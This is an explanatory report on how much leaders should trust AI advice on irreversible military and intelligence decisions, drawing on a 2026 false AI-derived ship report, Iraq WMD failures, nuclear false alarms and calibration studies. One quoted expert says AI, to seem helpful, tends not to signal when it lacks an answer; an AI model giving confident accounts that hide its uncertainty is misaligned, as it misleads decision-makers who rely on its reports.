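# How Far Leaders Should Trust AI Advice on Irreversible, High-Stakes Decisions

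## The problem: advice that cannot be checked before acting

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, forecast events and suggest courses of action. Some of the output reaches people who can order a strike or the seizure of a ship. AI advice is any assessment, forecast or recommendation produced wholly or partly by an AI system and given to a decision-maker. How far that person should trust it depends partly on the system's accuracy and partly on the decision, because nobody can undo a missile strike and a leader often has to choose before anyone can find out whether the advice was right.

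### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

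An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. That second use may have done as much harm as the first. Officers who see a chatbot's answer on a colleague's screen know to ask where it came from, but when the same answer arrives in a standard report, they usually have good reason to assume that someone has already asked.

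Two of CNN's four sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two described military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked harder at the underlying intelligence only just before the operation, and then found that AI had helped to produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war". Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is still unclear exactly how the officials found the error. This matters because the military has a safeguard if a routine review caught the mistake, but was only lucky if one uneasy officer did.

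This account rests on four anonymous sources and one news organisation. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, though IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failure. The report is best treated as credible, with its details still unsettled.

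The case can be explained without unusual incompetence, however. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. That description fits the analyst better than the commanders, because they seem not to have known that an automated system was involved at all.

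### Irreversibility, calibration and trust

An irreversible decision is one whose main consequences nobody can undo without unacceptable losses. The interception stayed reversible for a surprisingly long time because the planes could turn round. Once armed Americans were on a Chinese deck, and certainly once anyone had fired, no order from Washington could have restored the earlier position. Holding back can be irreversible too. Had the report been true, the ship might have delivered its cargo while officials were still checking, and the parts would have been gone. Waiting when in doubt therefore has its own risks, although it is often a good rule.

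Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. Suppose an AI system makes ten forecasts, such as that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month or that a convoy will turn north, and gives each an 80% chance. If eight come true, the record matches the stated probability. The two failures do not count against the system's calibration, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. If only five come true, the system looks overconfident, and if all ten do, it looks too cautious.

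Eight correct forecasts out of ten give a leader some evidence that a system's "80%" claims are well calibrated, but less than it seems. If the events are independent, a perfectly calibrated system will get exactly eight right in only about 30% of such runs. A system whose "80%" claims come true 60% of the time will still get eight or more right in about one run in six.

A single success is even weaker evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for a US government client. The invasion happened, but that doesn't show that 80% was the right probability, because a forecast of 60% or 95% would also have made invasion the likelier outcome. If Russia had not invaded, that would not have proved the forecast wrong either, because it left a 20% chance of no invasion.

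Trust and reliance should be distinguished because one often occurs without the other. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will be right, while reliance is acting on the advice or skipping one's own checks because of it. An officer may distrust a system but still rely on it at night when there is nothing else to go on. A minister may think highly of a forecast and ignore it for political reasons. In the ship case, the people who sent up aircraft relied on a chatbot's output, though as far as anyone knows they had no attitude towards the chatbot.

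Calibrated trust means relying on an adviser as much as its reliability on the kind of question at hand warrants. The kind of question matters because a system may be excellent at finding vehicles in satellite images and poor at guessing what their commander intends. British officials seem to make a similar distinction. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups across the UK's intelligence and assessment bodies and ran a tabletop exercise with senior officials. Decision-makers had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes. They were also readier to trust an AI-derived finding when non-AI sources supported it. These attitudes are sensible, but calibrated trust depends on whether the same people would act on them with a boarding party waiting, which one simulated exercise can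 show only in part.

### What stops a leader from checking

An unverifiable assessment is a judgement that nobody can check before the leader must decide, and sometimes not even afterwards. Several obstacles can prevent checking, and they call for different remedies.

Often the advice could be checked, but not before the decision is due. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computerised warning of an American missile launch and correctly decided to treat it as false. The time pressure does not always come from the enemy. On the first day of the 2026 war, US forces struck 1,000 targets in Iran, an average of one every minute and a half, in a barrage that Keating says AI software made possible. One of the targets was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely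 cause. A lack of time that day does not explain why the data was old, since somebody could have checked it in the weeks before. When time is the obstacle, the remedy is usually to check earlier or slow down.

In other cases, the act itself removes the evidence. A system might estimate an 80% chance that a neighbouring state will attack within a week unless the leader strikes first. If the leader strikes, nobody will ever learn whether the attack was coming, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had waited. In the case of the ship, by contrast, boarding would have revealed the cargo within the hour, but it would have meant a confrontation with China.

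Acting on a warning also makes the system's record less reliable, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the system gives ten such warnings, each at 80%, and the leader acts on the eight that seem most convincing. Only the other two can be scored. The system could be badly wrong about all eight warnings the leader acted on, and its record would not show it. Worse, a series of pre-emptive strikes followed by quiet looks like a series of successes.

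A leader can also have plenty of time and see exactly what happens, yet still not know whether the adviser deserved to be believed, because there are too few similar cases. Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and one nuclear power has not boarded another's merchant ship during a war with a third country often enough to give a frequency to compare with the stated probability. Analysts can widen the comparison to all boardings at sea, or to all crises between nuclear powers, but each choice gives a different base rate (how often an event occurs in comparable situations), and the data cannot be used to determine which choice is right.

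These obstacles can occur together. A warning that a nuclear attack is about to begin leaves leaders only minutes to decide, could prompt a response that would destroy the evidence, and has almost no precedents. Delay helps when time is the only thing missing, but it can't make up for a lack of precedents, and when the advice is to strike first, the adviser has already called delay dangerous.

### How the advice reaches a leader

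The most established route is through analysts. Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for insights derived partly or wholly from machine learning, including large language models (the technology behind chatbots). In the British system, AI can enter when agencies collect information or when assessment staff process it. Either way, all-source analysts, who combine every kind of intelligence into one judgement, are responsible for putting the AI's contribution in context and explaining its limits. Hughes and colleagues also warn against leaving AI out, because there is now far more data than people can read, and an assessment body that refuses the tools may miss an important pattern.

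The ship report also came from an analyst, but the analyst's contribution seems to have hidden the AI's limits when it should have made them clear. Schuler writes that CNN found different parts of the US military and intelligence community using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Many people could write such reports. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes, from CNN's report, a Pentagon memo about putting leading models in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels.

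Military decision support systems analyse data and suggest conclusions or options, which a human may accept or reject. The Pentagon's best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which assists with command and targeting. Maven's part in the Minab strike is still in question, and Palantir has since upgraded it to re-review the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to put their technology on classified networks. One stated purpose was to "augment warfighter decision-making", as quoted in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

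Leaders may also ask a chatbot for advice. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggested why at a University of Virginia conference in April 2026. According to the summary in NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), she said that many leaders have been sceptical of intelligence since the failure over Iraq, and that when they cannot see the sources and methods behind a conclusion, they may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers. But how a chatbot reaches its answer is also hard to inspect, and Hersman added that AI, in the interest of being helpful, tends not to indicate when it lacks an answer.

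A US president may already have come to trust a chatbot more after one success on a fairly easy question. Goddard (2026), in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, quotes a TIME magazine account of a December 2025 meeting at which President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Among other things, he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump, according to officials, came away thinking Grok ingenious. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) makes clear that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. Correctly predicting that some people would cheer the fall of an unpopular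 ruler is little evidence that the same chatbot can predict whether a raid will succeed or who will govern the country a year later.

Asking an AI directly also removes the analyst whose job is to state the limits of the advice, and perhaps the written record. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump in October 2026 to argue that such questions and answers are presidential records under federal law. Their concern was accountability, but a simpler reason to keep the exchanges is that forecasts can't be scored later unless they are saved.

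Advice that comes by any of these routes goes through much the same steps. A model takes in evidence and produces a probability, or a sentence that implies one. Somebody has to judge how much the model's past record shows about its reliability, especially for disasters so rare that the record contains none. The model's training, the wording of the question or data planted by an adversary may have slanted the answer. An analyst or the software then puts the answer into words or numbers, which the leader reads with some mixture of deference and suspicion. Staff check for errors if they have time. Finally, the leader decides whether the probability is above the decision threshold, above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. Most of these steps are older than AI, and the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons went wrong with only human analysts involved.

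## What past intelligence failures show

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told their government that Iraq had biological weapons plants it could move to evade inspectors. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no trace of them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traces the claim almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission, which the president had appointed, interviewed many of the people who handled the claim, so readers can see where the error arose and why nobody stopped it.

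*AI and Expertise* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal by an analyst using the pen name Martin, points out that decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles. They delegate both gathering the evidence and interpreting it to an intelligence service. In Curveball's case, people at several stages also delegated the checking, often to someone who thought it was another person's job.

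### From Curveball to the estimate

Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him but would not give the Americans access to him, saying he refused to talk to them. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was honest. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated. But analysts in Washington could do little more than ask whether his story was consistent and whether the equipment he described would work. They decided that the equipment would work, and the October estimate called him "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible,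 but a president or minister would naturally read it as a judgement that he was reliable.

Meanwhile the wording became steadily firmer, as the WMD Commission's quotations show.

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which "we cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
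| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement | "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The December 2000 report was good because it stated that the story came from one source and that nobody had confirmed it. Most of Curveball's reporting had arrived by September 2001. The two firmest statements came a year later, although by then the agencies had learned little more about the laboratories and had more reasons to doubt Curveball.

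British assessments had a similar problem. The Butler Review of 2004, which Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry quoted in its 2016 report, concluded that the intelligence on mobile laboratories had been reported to London inaccurately, and that accurate reports would not have supported the judgement that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Drogin and Goetz quoted five senior German intelligence officials who said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The account is convenient for the Germans, who had agreed in December 2002 that Washington could use his information in public, but it fits Butler's finding.

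### Where the doubts went

Several people noticed that something was wrong with Curveball, but the October estimate did not mention their reports. An American official who met him in May 2000 reported that he seemed badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

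That autumn, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans asked the German service's representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball crazy and perhaps a fabricator, and warned that his service would deny these doubts if anyone asked. The division chief passed this on to three offices but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. The officers who doubted Curveball did not know how much of the case depended on him, and the weapons analysts, who did know, believed him.

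The two sides met on 19 December. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that his reporting had declined once he had the equivalent of a green card. She also said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The aide who had called the meeting thought the analyst knew the case best. He wrote a summary that opened with five reasons to believe Curveball and put the doubts further down. His boss, CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, later said he did not remember hearing of the meeting.

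Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts. The division chief says he warned both McLaughlin and Tenet in the final days before the speech, and both deny it. The commission concluded that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. That conclusion seems right whether or not the division chief gave those warnings.

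AI could make this loss of caveats rarer or more common, depending on how agencies use it. According to GovExec (2026), CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. Such a comparison might well have caught the ambiguous "credible". Editing for clarity is riskier, because an editor who does not know why a caveat is there may shorten "credible reporting from a single source suggests" to "Iraq has".

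The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that readers of a finished document don't see the analyst's doubts about sources, and suggests that AI tools could record those doubts in a searchable log. The division chief could have used such a log to find out how much depended on Curveball. It would have helped Powell only if someone on his staff had thought to search it. Without a log, AI drafting probably makes caveats more likely to be lost, because it adds another rewrite between the source and the reader. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which there may be no analyst who remembers what the draft left out.

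### One source that looked like several

The October estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. The CIA had already judged one of those three to be a fabricator, and another later took his story back.

Agreement among independent sources justifies more confidence than repeated reports from one source. Suppose a leader starts at even odds that the laboratories exist, and thinks a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. One report moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Reports from four such sources, each independent of the others, move them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. A hundred reports from one man leave the odds close to 3 to 1, because if he invented the first report, he probably invented the others.

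Repetition can make one source look like several. The WMD Commission found that frequent items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief, the short articles the president receives each morning, gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. In Britain, one informant was behind the claim that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, records that his five reports fed into five assessments and an update in about six months. An official wrote that the reports were not crucial to the key judgements but had increased confidence in them. British intelligence had attached a caution about the informant's links to Iraqi opposition groups. The Iraq Inquiry also records that British intelligence came to question the 45-minute report after the war.

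The known fabricator's claims stayed in use because of poor record-keeping. Defense HUMINT issued a warning notice about him in May 2002, but neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to rely on memory, and by July his claims were back in finished intelligence. They later reached Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two preparatory meetings but did not realise that the material came from the fabricator.

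Software could prevent most errors of this kind by linking every withdrawn report to the papers that cite it, and this would need little or no AI. Hidden dependence between sources is harder to detect, and AI may make it worse. A chatbot that reads 100 reports, an allied government's dossier and the press coverage of both will find a lot of apparent agreement. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) recommends using several models together with human judgement. This is a sensible protection against errors peculiar to one model, but several models given Curveball's reports could all have rated his claims as credible.

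### Searches that found nothing

Analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. They had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making far more biological agent than they had thought. The WMD Commission criticises them for letting their suspicion harden until contrary evidence could no longer weaken it, but does not blame them for starting with it.

Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA interpreted years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden".

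Deception was a reasonable hypothesis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But if finding a laboratory would raise the probability that laboratories exist, failing to find one must lower it. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that the laboratories exist, and each independent search has a 50% chance of finding one if they do. After three failed searches, the probability should be about 33%. Better concealment would make the drop smaller but wouldn't eliminate it. If each search had only a 10% chance of finding a laboratory, the probability should still fall to about 74%.

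Pfaff argues that generative AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations and shape how they frame a problem before they weigh the evidence. Her article includes no experiment measuring the size of this effect. If she is right, AI would have made the Iraq error more likely, because the mainstream view in 2002 was that Iraq had the weapons. But an analyst could also ask a model what each piece of evidence would look like if the laboratories did not exist, and get an answer in seconds. Asking that question would probably help the analyst, while only asking the model to strengthen the draft would probably mislead them.

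### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false, but fighters had already taken off.

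On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing for no apparent reason. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors showed no attack. Engineers later traced the fault to a failed computer chip.

Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out the launches, because missiles so far away would still have been below the horizon. Petrov treated the alarm as false because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had flaws. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

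The American officers could check their screens against separate instruments, but Petrov mainly had his own idea of how a war would begin. That idea could have been wrong, since a small first salvo against the Soviet leadership would have been strange but not impossible.

Keating notes that people who want a "human in the loop" on nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind, and that the same idea lay behind a 2024 US–Chinese statement against giving AI the authority to launch. Petrov's case is weak evidence that human review is reliable. None of the three alarms involved a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right each time. A reviewer who wrongly accepted one false alarm in five would still have about an even chance of judging all three correctly. Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in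 Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

AI would probably make a fault like the one in 1980 easier to catch, because software can readily flag missile counts that change erratically. An error like the one in 1979 could become harder to catch if an AI system combined all the data into a single assessment, since officers would no longer see conflicting readings from separate instruments. Doubts like Petrov's may also become rarer, because a chatbot can easily give an officer a plausible reason why an enemy would fire only five missiles. Edmondson adds in *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026) that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make restraint harder to sustain.

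### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms decay. He thought the usual remedies either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

False alarms can make later warnings less persuasive. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues. In October he rightly challenged the intelligence officers but could not persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked.

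Lessons from different failures can also conflict. Betts cites a Senate committee's finding that leaders in the 1974 Cyprus crisis paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis. In 1973, officials had made largely the opposite mistake, disregarding raw warning signs that contradicted finished analysis. Reorganisation had a poor record too. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed new intelligence posts and units for Israel, but the United States already had equivalents and had failed to foresee the same war.

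Another remedy is to let advocates of rival views argue in front of the leader. Betts objected that this strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that non-expert leaders struggle to judge between experts. The December meeting about Curveball followed much the same pattern.

Iraq fits less well with another part of Betts's argument, which blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Powell was trying to remove bad intelligence, but the agencies did not tell him which intelligence was bad. The WMD Commission accepted that some error was unavoidable but held that the agencies could have been less wrong and more candid about what they did not know. At least some remedies are also simply improvements, since attaching a fabrication notice to a fabricated report creates no obvious new danger.

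Leaders can accept that some failures are inevitable and still reduce their number. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy used broken Japanese codes to prepare an ambush at Midway. War Room, the US Army War College's podcast, introduced an interview with Betts by observing that intelligence successes far outnumber failures but attract less attention. Betts's argument is most convincing about surprise attacks, where an enemy works to defeat each new safeguard, and least convincing about record-keeping.

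AI eases one of the constraints Betts described, the shortage of time. He recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work. A model can summarise such analyses, or write the case against an estimate, in minutes. But the summary may omit caveats, and a leader who receives a fluent counter-argument to every estimate will probably stop reading the counter-arguments.

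Elazar's problem may get worse with AI, because a system that watches more indicators can issue more warnings that come to nothing. Setting it to warn less often makes it more likely to miss a real threat. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, dismissed predictions of war every year, and said he had been wrong only twice.

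## How accurate AI systems' stated probabilities are

The Foreign Office official could at least say how often he had been wrong. A leader who reads that an AI system puts the chance of an attack at 80% needs to know how often the system has been wrong. Staff also need to know how the system produced the number, because a language model can produce an "80%" in several ways, and what the figure means depends on the method.

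### How a language model produces a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer is to be right. This takes a single query and works with any chatbot, and it is the kind of number a president typing into a chatbot would get. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution that the number may partly reflect how the prompt is framed. Models also round, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that on questions about life expectancy, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The difference between 80% and 85% from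 a chatbot therefore usually means little.

A more dangerous error occurs when a model is asked how likely an event is and instead states how confident it is in its own answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was nearly sure the answer was "no" should have written a number like 5. GPT-5.2 seems often to have written 95 instead. Only 34% of the 104 events to which it gave 90% or more happened. Yet by another of Nel's measures, about 72% of its answers at that level were right, and both figures can hold only if many of those answers were "no". An aide who copied only the number into a briefing could therefore have told a minister that an event was almost certain when the model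 had predicted that it would not happen.

Researchers can also read a model's probabilities directly. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. If a question has options A to D, researchers read the probability of each letter as the next token when the model answers, then rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100%. If A has 42% and the four together have 70%, the model's confidence in A is 60%. This measures how likely the model is to write "A", which may differ from how likely A is to be right.

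Many companies do not release token probabilities, and written reasoning makes them nearly useless. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the next token will almost certainly be C, even if the reasoning was weak. In the three models that Michael and colleagues could compare, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated ones and were often slightly worse calibrated.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and count how often the answers agree. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many queries and measures only consistency. Twenty runs that all rely on a source like Curveball may agree and still be wrong. Counting answers is especially misleading for forecasts. If a model's reasoning points to a 30% chance of war, "no" is the better answer, so all twenty answers may be "no", which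 will look like certainty. Staff who want a forecast should ask for a probability in each run and take the median.

### How researchers score probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

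Under this scoring rule, forecasters do worse on average if they overstate or understate a probability. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.16. One who says 100% to sound decisive, or 60% to be safe, can expect a worse score of 0.20.

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of events that happened:

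Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |share that happened in bin b − average probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the edges of the bins. It also ignores something that leaders need. Suppose two systems each forecast the same ten events, of which eight happen.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 80% for all ten | 90% for the eight that happened, 20% for the two that did not |
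| Calibration error | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.016 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which two events will fail to happen. System B is a little too cautious at both ends but far more useful. A vendor that advertises a tiny calibration error may be selling a system like A, so a buyer should also ask for the Brier score and the score a constant forecast would have got on the same questions.

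### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The sets included science trivia, reading comprehension, logic problems from the US law school admission test, and a task in which the model judged whether a supplied answer was true. Across all questions, the models gave their chosen answers 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

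That nine-point average combines opposite errors. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, but they tended to be overconfident on the logic problems, where they got only 59% right.

Trivia and logic questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test in which only the difficulty changes. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. The models were overconfident on the 1-year range, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%, but underconfident on the 20-year range, where their average confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%.

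Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical and doesn't involve vanity. Confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence does. This is a problem for leaders because their staff usually settle the easy questions and pass on the hard ones. A system with a respectable average record will probably be overconfident on the questions that reach leaders.

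Reasoning models did much better than chat models on the life-expectancy test. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence followed the real probability more closely (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48). The worst model, Claude Haiku 3, stated about 80% confidence on average for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right, and its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. But the models may have seen published life-expectancy tables in training, and no such tables exist for what a foreign military's leaders intend to do.

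The 11 models were five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six others (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). All have since been superseded, so the nine-point gap should not be used to correct a current model's stated probabilities. The hard-easy effect is more likely to last, because it appears in people as well as in models of very different sizes.

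ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter were spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations, and another asked for particular words in well-known books. The rest were questions that a model could not answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered everything three times.

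On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser, although several of them had reasonable accuracy. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

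Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. The researchers stress that Gemini, the most accurate model with 82.7% right, was not the best calibrated, but its score matches Claude's to three decimal places. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. To come so close with far fewer right answers, the volunteer must have been better than the two models at telling good answers from guesses.

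The other models were five versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Newer models have overtaken all 15.

### Forecasts of world events

A quiz question already has an answer, so a model is unsure only because it lacks knowledge, whereas a forecast also involves chance. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) separates the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove from the randomness in events themselves. No leader could have predicted exactly how a mob or a storm would behave, however much intelligence they had. Good quiz scores are therefore only indirect evidence about forecasting, and tournaments on real events are better evidence.

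Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasting programs ("bots") with ten professional forecasters it picks for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) explains the scoring rule behind these points. On a yes-or-no question, the rule divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the result. A 20-point gap means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With a 0.26-point gap, the bots typically gave it about 69.8%.

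The summer difference between the two teams was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this does not prove that they are equal. Working back from the p-value suggests that the real gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals, so an agency that averages many AI systems should choose good ones first.

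In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, AI did better still. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held half of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first AI win in the cup. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. One cup is still modest evidence, because winning a large contest usually takes luck as well as skill.

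Results from ForecastBench, a separate test, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable each year.

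Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow them even when traders overreact to news. The company has an obvious interest and admits that it has few comparisons of its own. The objection is still fair, because a system can score well on a market question by staying close to the market price, and a leader's most sensitive questions have no market to copy.

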